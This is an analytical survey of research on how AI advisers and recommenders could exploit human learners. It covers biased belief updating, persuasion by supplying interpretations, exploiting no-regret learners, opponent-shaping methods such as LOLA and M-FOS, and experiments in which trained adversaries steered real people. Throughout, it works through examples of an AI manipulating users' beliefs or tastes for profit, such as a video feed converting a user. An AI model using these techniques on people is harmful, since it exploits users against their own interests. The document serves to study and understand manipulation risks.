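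People may draw better conclusions from what they see than from what they have to imagine. Cohen and Li (2022) propose a version of the model in which people learn from observed events but neglect information from hypothetical ones. A user who thinks this way might correctly interpret an adviser's silence. She might still overpay after telling a shopping agent to buy from any seller who accepts her price, because she would have to imagine what a seller's acceptance would reveal. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the original model to games with several stages, which a model of a long conversation would need.

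### Expectations that are right on average

People can also be deceived when their expectations are accurate but too coarse. In *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), which became *A Theory of Deception* (2010), people group situations together and know only how others behave on average within each group. They use those averages to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. This model also drops the premise that people know the other side's policy.

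Ettinger and Jehiel's example is the belief that liars avoid eye contact. An AI equivalent might be the belief that biased assistants don't cite sources. Suppose 40% of assistants are impartial and always cite sources. The other 60% earn commissions and cite sources only when the user is about to buy something, which happens in 10% of conversations. A user who knows only these overall rates and sees a citation calculates the probability that the assistant is impartial as 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 0.87. But when she is about to buy something, every assistant cites sources, so the correct probability is still 0.4.

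Her overall rates are accurate, so further experience won't correct her unless she starts keeping separate records for conversations about purchases. The trick fails if those conversations are too common. If she trusts an assistant only when she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be impartial, the trick fails once they make up more than two thirds of all conversations.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, tested a related tactic, in which senders tell the truth until the period that matters most, then lie. Senders did this about a quarter of the time, and it earned more than their other strategies. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were not cautious in the key period. The results fit a model in which three quarters of the participants reason coarsely. That estimate comes from one kind of laboratory game, so it may not apply to people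 using an AI assistant they know well.

### Mistakes in updating and choosing

A user may know the adviser's exact rule and still update her beliefs incorrectly. Geoffroy de Clippel and Xu Zhang (2022) drop the assumption that people update correctly and study how they can be persuaded. Such errors can occur even when the shopping adviser publishes its rule. As before, one product in three suits the user, and she gains 6 by buying a product that suits her and loses 6 by buying one that doesn't.

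Suppose she overreacts, moving one and a half times as far from her prior as she should. She then buys when the correct probability that the product is suitable is only 4/9, so the adviser can recommend five eighths of the unsuitable products instead of half. She loses 0.5 on average, even though she knows the rule.

If she underreacts and moves her belief only half as far as she should, the adviser has to be more honest to persuade her. It can recommend only a quarter of the unsuitable products, and she gains 1 on average, whereas a perfectly rational user gains nothing. The formula for neglect with χ = 0.5 gives the same beliefs, so neglecting an adviser's motives can help a user.

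Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, drop the assumption that people always choose the best action given what they believe. Their receivers may choose any action whose expected payoff is within γ of the best available. With γ = 0.6, our shopper might buy a product that has only a 0.45 probability of suiting her, or refuse one with a probability as high as 0.55. The adviser earns about 3.2 if her mistakes favour it and can secure about 2.8 if they don't, compared with 3 from a perfect reasoner.

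Chen and Lin prove that small mistakes, including small errors in updating, generally have small effects on the sender's payoff, provided that each action is the only best one in some state. The result suggests that an adviser needs large errors to gain much from a single act of persuasion. A receiver who learns over many rounds can be easier to exploit, even though each of her choices looks nearly optimal.

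### Supplying an interpretation

An adviser can also persuade people without giving them new facts. In *Using Models to Persuade* (2021), Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study a persuader who proposes a way to interpret facts the receiver already has. The receiver adopts this interpretation if it makes those facts more probable than her own does, then uses it to update her beliefs.

Suppose a fund is equally likely to be good, beating the market in 75% of years, or bad, beating it in 25%. It lost to the market for three years and then beat it for three. A user interprets the wins and losses as cancelling out, so she still thinks the fund is equally likely to be good or bad. An AI financial adviser tells her that a new manager arrived three years ago, so the earlier results were noise, with wins and losses equally likely. The record is about four times as probable under this story as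 under her interpretation. She accepts the story and becomes 96% sure that the fund is good.

If the good years had come first, the adviser could have said that only the early results reflected the manager's skill. That story would have fitted the record equally well and had the same effect. In Bayesian persuasion, beliefs must average to the prior, but here the adviser can raise her confidence in either case. The model drops the assumption that people update correctly, because someone who did would take into account that the adviser chose the story after seeing the record.

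### Telling bias from preference

An analyst has so many biases to choose from that they could find manipulation in every case or in none. Suppose a marketplace buyer pays 50 for an item worth 10 after the adviser hides its value. She may have wanted value for money and not considered the adviser's motive, or she may be rational and like buying whatever the adviser lists, in which case it has not misled her.

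Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a person's behaviour alone does not determine what they want. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. The result holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

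Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. One of the simplest is that she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Another explanation reverses a realistic one, so that she wants the opposite of what the realistic one says and is systematically bad at getting it. It predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple as the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that realistic explanations are more complicated than the simplest ones because they have to describe every bias in detail.

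An AI system that assumes people are rational may show them manipulative advertisements and infer from the resulting purchases that they love the products. But a system that treats people as irrational may have a reason to override their choices for their own good. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her behaviour serves her reward function badly. On this definition, even failing to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding.

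Eyster and Rabin suggest making biases harder to invent by requiring a single value of χ to explain a person's behaviour across different games. Experimenters can also fix what participants stand to gain, which makes it less plausible that they wanted to overpay. These tests can reject a particular theory of bias, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to them because they rely on the assumption that participants want the money.

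Armstrong and Mindermann accept that we need such assumptions, which they call *normative*. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker against Bob. She may want to win and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his hand is better. The steps in her reasoning could show which explanation is right, although someone would still have to establish what those steps meant.

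A more practical test would be to tell the marketplace buyer that the adviser hides low values. If she then offers less, neglect is a better explanation than a fondness for listed goods. This assumes that the news changed her beliefs and not her tastes, which few people would dispute. The impossibility result shows that some assumption is necessary, but some are more credible than others. Analysts can also name the bias and the person's wants before they see how she behaves, which limits their freedom to choose an explanation that fits afterward.

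### Mistaken beliefs and changed wants

In all of these models, a person can be misled but her wants stay fixed. The closest to an exception is an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann, in which an AI can make a person behave as if she had a different reward function. This could mean that her wants have changed and she now pursues the new ones rationally, or that her wants are the same and the AI has forced her to act against them. Both interpretations predict the same behaviour, but only the first is preference influence.

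Mistaken beliefs can still expose a person to preference influence. Suppose Bob will leave a video service if he thinks it is more than 10% likely to show him conspiracy theories constantly. He knows that it does this to one user in twenty, but not how it chooses them, so he expects to gain 50 − 500 × 0.05 = 25 by staying. If the service selects the users it can convert, and Bob is one of them, he stays and is converted, which leaves him 450 worse off by his original preferences.

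## Exploiting a learner whose rule is known

Some people respond to an AI system by trying things, keeping a rough tally of what has worked, and doing more of whatever has worked best, without forming a view of the system's motives. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied what the other side can gain from someone like this if it knows how she learns. They call her the learner and the other side the optimizer. The two play the same game for T rounds, the learner by her rule and the optimizer however it likes.

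### Regret, swap regret and mean-based learning

Let a_t and b_t be the optimizer's and the learner's actions in round t, and let u_L(a, b) be the learner's payoff. Her *regret* is what the best single action would have earned against the same moves, minus what she actually earned:

Reg = max_b Σ u_L(a_t, b) − Σ u_L(a_t, b_t).

A *no-regret learner* is one whose expected regret grows more slowly than T, whatever the optimizer does, so her regret per round shrinks towards zero.

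*Swap regret* asks more of her. It is the most she could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another, and doing the same for each of her other actions:

SwapReg = max_π Σ [u_L(a_t, π(b_t)) − u_L(a_t, b_t)],

where π gives each action its replacement.

Let σ_b be the total that action b would have earned so far. A learner is *γ-mean-based* if she plays b with probability at most γ whenever σ_b trails another action's total by more than γT. A *mean-based learner* is one for whom γ shrinks to zero as T grows, so she nearly always plays an action whose total is at or near the highest. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which plays each action b with probability proportional to e^(ησ_b), where η sets how strongly it favours actions with higher totals.

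### What a patient optimizer can secure

Let V be the optimizer's Stackelberg value in a single round. Deng and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, the optimizer can earn at least (V − ε)T, minus a term that grows more slowly than T, over T rounds against any no-regret learner. They assume that each of the learner's actions is sometimes better than every mixture of the others.

To do this, the optimizer plays its Stackelberg commitment every round, adjusted slightly so that the response it wants is strictly the learner's best. Any other response then gives the learner a lower expected payoff, by at least a fixed amount. Because the learner's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, she can choose other responses in only a vanishing share of them.

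In the feed game, for instance, the service might hold back 60% of the time. The user then earns 1.2 a round by relying on the feed and 1 by staying guarded. If her regret over 10,000 rounds is 100, she stays guarded in at most 500 of them. The service averages at least 3.3 a round, compared with 2 in the only equilibrium of the one-shot game. It doesn't have to promise anything, because a learner responds to what the service usually does.

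Deng and colleagues also identify three cases in which the optimizer can't average more than V in the long run.

- *The players' payoffs always add up to the same constant.* The learner's regret guarantee sets a floor under her total, which puts a ceiling on the optimizer's.
- *The learner has no swap regret.* Sort the rounds by the action she played. Within each group, her action was nearly a best response to the optimizer's average play in that group, so the optimizer averaged at most about V there.
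- *The learner has only two actions.* She can then swap in only three ways: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from the exchange is the sum of the other two gains, so if she has no regret, she has no swap regret either.

The user in the feed game has only two actions, so the service gains nothing by baiting her. Suppose it holds back for 5,000 rounds and then pushes for 5,000. A user who picks the action with the better record so far relies on the feed to the end, because the early good rounds are enough to offset the later bad ones. The service averages (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, which is its Stackelberg value.

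### A learner with three actions

With a third action, the order of play can matter. Deng and colleagues give a game with these payoffs when γ = 0.01, the optimizer's listed first.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants the learner to answer Bottom with Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, she prefers Mid, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whichever column she plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

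Suppose the optimizer now plays Top for 5,000 rounds and then Bottom for 5,000, against an idealised learner who always plays the action with the best record.

| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 0 | 500 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −500 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | 9,000 | 0 |

By round 5,000, Left's record is 500, Right's is 0 and Mid's is −5,000. Left loses its lead after 500 rounds of Bottom. Mid is the best answer to Bottom, but its record takes the whole second half to climb back to 0, so Right leads until the end.

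The learner finishes with 0. She would have earned −4,500 by playing Left throughout and 0 by playing Mid or Right throughout, so she has no regret. But she would have earned 4,500 more if she had played Mid each time she played Right, and only swap regret measures this loss.

A learner who kept swap regret low would have noticed that Mid would have earned her more than Right in the rounds when she played Right, and would have switched. The idealised learner is somewhat easier to predict than a real algorithm, but the result doesn't depend on that. Deng and colleagues' bounds imply that the same plan earns at least about 4,700 against any learner who is γ-mean-based with γ = 0.01.

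Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove a converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learning rule can be made to incur swap regret R, then in some game an optimizer can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg total against that rule. Low swap regret is therefore necessary as well as sufficient for a learner who wants protection in every game. Known algorithms can keep it low when she has few actions, since their swap regret for N actions is at most on the order of √(TN log N).

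Private information weakens this protection. If the learner has a type that the optimizer can't see, such as how much she values a product, keeping swap regret low for each type separately is not enough. Mansour and colleagues define a stricter measure that is enough, but the running time of their algorithm for it can grow exponentially with the number of types.

### Her record as a state

To predict a mean-based learner, the optimizer needs only the differences between her actions' running totals. In the three-action game, these are Left's lead over Right and Mid's lead over Right. Each round of Top raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 1. Each round of Bottom lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1. The optimizer plays Top for 5,000 rounds, which moves the two leads from (0, 0) to (500, −5,000). It then plays Bottom for 5,000 rounds, which moves them through (0, −4,500),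 where Right takes the lead, to (−4,500, 0), where Mid is about to take it.

Deng and colleagues show that, in the long run, the best plan fixed in advance against a mean-based learner is the one that takes her record of how well each option has done along the best path for the optimizer. The optimizer thus faces a control problem, as an AI does with any person who follows a fixed rule. Unlike Bob's cognitive state, her record doesn't include her tastes. The optimizer changes what she has learned about her options, but not her payoffs.

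### Persuading a learner

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) applies these ideas to persuasion. The sender doesn't commit in advance to a rule for choosing messages, and the receiver doesn't know the sender's rule but learns from past rounds how to respond to each message. If the sender uses the same rule in every round, he can earn nearly as much as he would with commitment.

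The prosecutor, for example, gets no convictions if he can't commit and the judge reasons strategically. He could get convictions in close to 60% of cases if the judge instead learned from experience how often each kind of report had been right, provided that she eventually found out who was guilty. His shortfall from 60% can be as large as roughly the square root of her average regret, up to a constant factor. If that regret is 0.002 per case, he gets only about 55% against some no-regret rules.

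A receiver with no swap regret limits the sender to about his commitment payoff, even if he sees her current strategy before choosing each message, but a mean-based receiver may let him earn more. In Lin and Chen's example, two equally likely states, A and B, replace Top and Bottom, and the receiver has the same payoffs as in the three-action game. The sender gains 2 if the receiver answers Right in state B, loses 2 if she answers Mid or Right in state A, and otherwise gets 0. He can't earn more than 0 by committing to a rule.

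For 5,000 rounds, he sends a green message in state A and a red one in state B, and she learns to answer green with Left and red with Mid. He then starts sending green in state B and a new blue message in state A. She answers green with Left about 250 more times and with Right about 2,250 times, which earns him about 4,500, or 0.45 a round. (Lin and Chen have him swap green and red instead. With the payoffs they print, her answers to red would then cost him about 5,000 and cancel the gain, so the blue message is needed.)

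Chen and Lin found that in one-shot persuasion, a receiver's small mistakes gain the sender little. The learner's mistakes here, by contrast, are large and systematic. Her regret doesn't measure them because no single way of answering each message would have done better over the whole period.

### How hard the best plan is to compute

Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best path. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) prove in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no efficient algorithm can find it in every game against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. Any efficient algorithm will, in some games, earn less than the best path would by at least a fixed amount per round.

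*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to every deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough, even if the optimizer may randomise each round and only has to match the best plan that doesn't randomise. The proof builds into the game the hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two linked. For each point, the optimizer has one action that builds up the record of a learner response it can profit from, and another that collects the profit while running that record down. If the optimizer builds up the records for two linked points, an "alarm" response that gives the optimizer nothing can end up with the best record. Any highly profitable plan therefore reveals a large set of unlinked points.

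In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, planning is easy. An optimizer that best-responds to the learner's current probabilities each round earns a total within the learner's regret bound of the best possible.

The hardness results offer learners little protection. They concern the worst case, in games that grow with the horizon and have exactly specified payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make planning easier. An optimizer can also profit without the best plan. It can compute its Stackelberg commitment efficiently, and the plan for the three-action game has only two steps. Some practical settings also have structure that helps the optimizer. Assos and colleagues cite work on auctions in which a seller can take nearly the whole value of the trade from a mean-based buyer, more than he could get from a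 strategic one.

### What the optimizer has to know

The two-step plan works against any mean-based learner, so the optimizer needs to know her payoffs but not her exact algorithm. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game in which an optimizer that doesn't know the payoffs needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of actions to find its Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner. It needs only polynomially many against any learner with no swap regret. A mean-based learner's long memory makes her exploitable, but it also makes her payoffs slow to discover, because each new test has to outweigh everything she has already seen.

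A company could get round this by studying other people first. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a large class of games, an accurate simulator of the learner reduces the number of interactions needed from exponential to polynomial. A service with records of millions of users might plausibly build one. But an optimizer that relies on a prediction of the learner's payoffs can't in general guarantee both near-Stackelberg earnings if the prediction is good and no regret of its own if it is bad. The paper also cites a proof in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) that an optimizer can't steer a no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome without some information about her algorithm or aims.

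Errors in the learner's own tally make her harder to predict, but alone they are weak protection against an optimizer. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies such errors in zero-sum games, where the most an optimizer can gain above the value of the game grows more slowly than T. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) had already constructed strategies that extract such gains from learners with exact tallies. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, the learner has a noisy tally and also gives each point in it less weight as the game goes on. Under standard conditions, a fixed strategy chosen without regard to the horizon gains at most a constant amount in total, because her chance of playing a bad response to it shrinks quickly enough. But an optimizer that varies its play and knows how the learner responds on average can often still gain an amount that grows like √T, the same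 rate as without noise.

When the game ends matters more. If the three-action game had stopped at round 5,500, the optimizer would have earned nothing. If it had continued past round 10,000, Mid would have taken the lead, and the optimizer would have lost 2 in each further round of Bottom. Someone who might leave at any moment is harder to exploit in this way, and *Noise Shapes the Surplus* cites work on contracts in which uncertainty about how long the interaction will last reduces the advantage of exploiting a learner.

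Other parties can also interfere. Suppose a rival service adds 1,000 to Mid's record halfway through the game. Mid then overtakes Right at round 9,000, and an optimizer that keeps to its plan earns 5,000 instead of 9,000.

Even the basic Stackelberg guarantee fails when there are several learners whose payoffs depend on one another, as with users of a social network. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example with two learners. The optimizer would get 0 in any Nash equilibrium between them, but they fall into a cycle in which it loses a third of a point per round. The paper proves a weaker guarantee, based on the worst *correlated equilibrium* among the learners, where their random choices may be linked.

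### Learning while tastes change

All these theorems assume that the learner's payoffs are fixed. Without that assumption, low swap regret gives the learner little protection. For example, Bob might decide each day whether to use the video service, and go back as long as his total enjoyment so far is not negative. As before, a harmless day is worth 10 to natural Bob, and a day of conspiracy theories is worth −90 to him, or 110 once he has been influenced. If the service shows him conspiracy theories on the first day, his total falls to −90 and he stays away.

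If it leaves him alone for ten days first, his total reaches 100. Exposure on the eleventh day cuts the total to 10, which is still enough to bring him back, and by then his tastes have changed. After thirty days, his total is 2,100. Staying away would have earned him 0, so he has no regret, and with only two actions he has no swap regret either. By his original preferences, the thirty days were worth 10 × 10 − 20 × 90 = −1,700. Neither kind of regret includes this loss because both are calculated from what Bob felt at the time, as is the real-time reward objective.

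## Opponent shaping as a model of an AI steering a human learner

An optimizer that exploits a learner's running totals does not change her payoffs. But a person's tastes may also change according to a rule, and an AI that knows the rule can choose its behaviour to influence the next change. Machine learning researchers call this *opponent shaping*. They developed it for AI systems that learn alongside one another, and they use "opponent" to mean any other learner, including a partner.

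### Differentiating through the other's next step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ be the parameters of the AI's policy and θ₂ those of the other learner's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected returns. A *naive learner* takes small steps in whatever direction raises its own return, as if the other side would never change:

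Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where η is the step size and ∇₂ is the slope with respect to θ₂. A LOLA agent takes this step into account.

1. It maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the other's next step, instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
2. If the step is small, this is roughly V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁.
3. The agent differentiates this with respect to θ₁, treating Δθ₂ as something that θ₁ affects. (For simplicity, Foerster and colleagues ignore the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂V₁.) It then moves in the direction

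∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

A naive learner would use only ∇₁V₁. The extra term multiplies how much the AI gains when the other's parameters change by how far the AI's own behaviour alters the direction in which the other learns. The term is zero if the other's behaviour doesn't affect the AI's return, which leaves the AI no reason to shape them, or if their learning doesn't depend on what the AI does, which leaves it no way to shape them.

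### A taste that follows what is served

Let y be how sensational a feed's content is, and x how sensational a user likes it to be. The AI's return is x − ½y², because users with a stronger taste for sensational content watch more, but such content puts off advertisers. The user's taste moves by gradient steps on −½(x − y)², so each step closes a fraction η of the gap between what she likes and what the feed serves. This expression describes how her taste moves and need not measure her welfare.

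Suppose her taste starts at 0 and η is 0.5. An AI that ignores her learning accounts only for the penalty on sensational content. The slope of its return is −y, so it ends at y = 0.

For a LOLA agent, a unit increase in x raises its payoff by 1, and a unit increase in y raises the slope that her taste follows by 1. The extra term is therefore 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. The total slope is −y + 0.5, so the AI settles at y = 0.5. Her taste follows to x = 0.5, and the AI earns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375.

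An AI with full foresight takes into account that the learner's taste, x, will eventually match whatever it serves, y. It therefore maximises y − ½y², which gives y = 1 and a return of 0.5. This is the Stackelberg value, since x = y is the learner's best response to a fixed y.

| The AI looks ahead | Content and final taste | AI's return | Her score by her final taste | Her score by her original taste |
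|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Two steps | 0.75 | 0.469 | 0 | −0.281 |
| To the end | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In every row, she gets exactly what she likes, judged by her final taste. A satisfaction survey at the end would therefore give the same result for the AI that left her taste alone as for the one that moved it furthest.

An AI can also influence preferences without shaping them. If her taste had started at 1, the AI that ignores learning would still have served 0, and her taste would have drifted to 0.

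Shaping helps the AI only if the AI is right about how she learns. If her taste stayed at 0, the one-step shaper would lose 0.125 by serving 0.5 and the far-sighted shaper would lose 0.5 by serving 1, so both would do better to ignore her learning.

### From one step to whole learning runs

LOLA looks only one step ahead and requires knowledge of the other player's learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes both limitations with M-FOS, a method that treats each complete learning run as a single long game.

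1. The shaper and a fresh learner start with new policies and play an episode.
2. The learner updates its policy by its own rule, which the shaper need not know.
3. The shaper looks at both policies, or at a record of play, and chooses its policy for the next episode.
4. After many episodes (100 in the simplest games), the shaper adds up its returns from the whole run and adjusts the way it chooses policies. It then starts again with another fresh learner.

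In the taste example, a shaper trained this way on long runs would learn to serve content close to 1 for most of each run, even though this loses money at first. It would cut back only in the last few steps, when too little time remained to earn back the loss by changing her taste.

When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS against naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned *extortion*, a kind of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. In the version of the game Lu and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. An extortioner could, for example, make its own gain over mutual defection three times the other player's. Against a player who always cooperates, it could do this by cooperating five times in seven on average. The cooperator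 then averages about −1.57 per round, which is better than the −2 it would get by always defecting, so a learner that follows its own payoff learns to cooperate. The extortioner averages about −0.71, more than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies M-FOS by using one network whose memory carries over between episodes. Learning-aware policy gradients, a 2025 method, also count rewards across several of the other player's updates. Ordinary trial and error then reinforces behaviour that makes the other player learn something useful to the agent.

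Advantage Alignment, also from 2025, gets a similar effect by changing one quantity in a standard training algorithm. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out for a player than that player's average in the same situation. Training normally makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, give the modified advantage, which for two players is

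A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A₁(k)] A₂(t),

where β sets the strength of shaping and γ discounts events that are further apart in time. The bracket totals the agent's recent advantages, and A₂(t) is the other player's advantage now. Suppose βγ is 0.5, and an action costs the agent 1 but benefits the other by 3. If the bracket is 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, so training reinforces the generous action. If things have gone badly and the bracket is −2, it is −4, so training discourages the action.

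The agent therefore learns to benefit others after they have benefited it. A feed trained this way might show a user what she enjoys just after she has done something profitable for the service. Duque and colleagues applied the method to a simulated economy of companies and investors facing climate risk, and it produced more total wealth than standard training. They first had to make spending on climate protection 70 times as effective, because there was hardly any conflict between private and common interests in the original simulation.

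### When both sides shape

Foerster and colleagues paired different learners in the same prisoner's dilemma, with these average scores per round.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Two naive learners end up defecting, while two LOLA agents usually learn tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. A second-order agent, which expects the other to use LOLA, does slightly worse than an ordinary LOLA agent. A naive learner does better against a shaper than against another naive learner, so shaping someone doesn't necessarily harm them.

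When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. This may be why LOLA agents sometimes leave a stable outcome that they should have kept. *LOQA* (2024) lists later attempts to fix LOLA, including one that makes the two agents' assumptions consistent and another that mixes LOLA with a more stable rule.

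M-FOS learns from results and assumes nothing about the other agent's learning rule, so it avoids the endless regress of agents anticipating each other's anticipation. Lu and colleagues first train it only against naive learners, then gradually replace those learners with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS commonly exploits naive learners but learns reciprocity when two M-FOS agents shape each other.

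*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) tests an explanation of cooperation from work on learning-aware policy gradients. In this explanation, agents learn to extort because extorting naive learners is profitable. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation until both cooperate.

Their agents adapt *in context*, meaning that they change their behaviour during an episode in response to what has happened in it, without any change to the network's parameters. Weis and colleagues took the explanation one step at a time:

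1. They trained an agent against many randomly chosen fixed strategies, without telling it which one it faced. It learned to work out its partner's strategy and respond well within a single episode of 100 rounds.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt.
3. They trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

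Agents also learned to cooperate when they played half their episodes against fixed strategies and half against each other. They ended up in mutual defection if they trained only with each other, or if the researchers told them who their opponent was. Adapting in context made each agent exploitable, and this mutual vulnerability led them to cooperate.

An AI that adapts quickly to each user might therefore be open to extortion too, and a user could in principle answer shaping with shaping. But the taste example differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can reach a cooperative outcome and each player's best direction of learning depends on the other player. In the taste example, the AI's slope is −y or −y + 0.5 regardless of the user's taste, so her own LOLA term is zero and she cannot shape the AI by changing her taste. She would need an action that affected the AI's return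 from serving a particular kind of content, such as ignoring that content.

### Language models shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping between two copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters. In each round of a game, each model chose between two actions by producing a single word or letter. Each trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner saw the last round's actions and updated its parameters after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of outcomes in the trial so far, and it updated only after the whole trial, so it could learn how its play affected the learner's updates.

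The table gives average payoffs per round after training. In *chicken*, going straight beats swerving, but it is disastrous if both players do it. In *stag hunt*, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting hares is safer. The modified prisoner's dilemma changes the shaper's payoffs so that the shaper does best when both players cooperate.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
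|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The same method led to near-total exploitation in some games and mutual benefit in others, depending on which benefited the shaper more. A model that received a summary of play but was trained in the ordinary way was not an effective shaper, so the running count alone didn't produce these results.

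In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper started by cooperating often. It then cooperated less, held steady for a while to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating. Its opponent ended with 0.10 a round, although it could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. A no-regret learner could not lose this much in the long run, so the limits on what an optimizer can extract from such a learner don't apply here. The opponent may have stopped trying alternatives and never discovered that defecting would have scored higher.

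These were short games between small models that could not talk to each other. They show that one language model can learn to steer another's training, but they are weak evidence about people, who don't learn by taking gradient steps on a payoff.

### Can an AI learn how people learn?

Treating a person as the learner in these models requires three main assumptions:

- The AI knows her update rule, or can learn it well enough to predict the effect of its actions.
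- It interacts with her often enough for small changes to add up.
- Her goals, or at least the rule by which her tastes change, stay the same while it shapes her.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, provide the best evidence for the first. They trained a neural network on records of people doing a task normally, so that it could predict people's choices. They then trained an adversary against this simulated person and tested it on real people. Using a simulated person solves a practical problem with M-FOS, which needs a large supply of fresh learners.

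In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and won a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary set which squares would pay. Its goal was to get people to choose one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 choices. The 157 participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

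The adversary rewarded the target when people were likely to choose it, and put rewards on the other square when they were unlikely to notice. Once someone had settled on the target, it kept them there with only occasional rewards. If they strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. It also learned that some people went straight back to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, so it placed a reward on the other square just after they left it.

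The steering depended on having the right model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues also built an adversary for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. It steered Q-learners to the target 73% of the time, but the network that imitated people only 58% of the time. The adversary built for people steered Q-learners to the target only 55% of the time. An AI that modeled people as Q-learners would therefore have lost most of its influence over them.

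In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it didn't see how each person responded. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 with a random order.

The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round. It earned more than a partner that repaid random amounts. The method can also make outcomes fairer, as another adversary, trained to equalise the two sides' earnings, reduced the gap between them.

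The adversaries changed what people did in all three tasks, but the experiments provide no evidence that the adversaries influenced people's preferences. People who chose the target square presumably still wanted smiley faces, and investors still wanted money.

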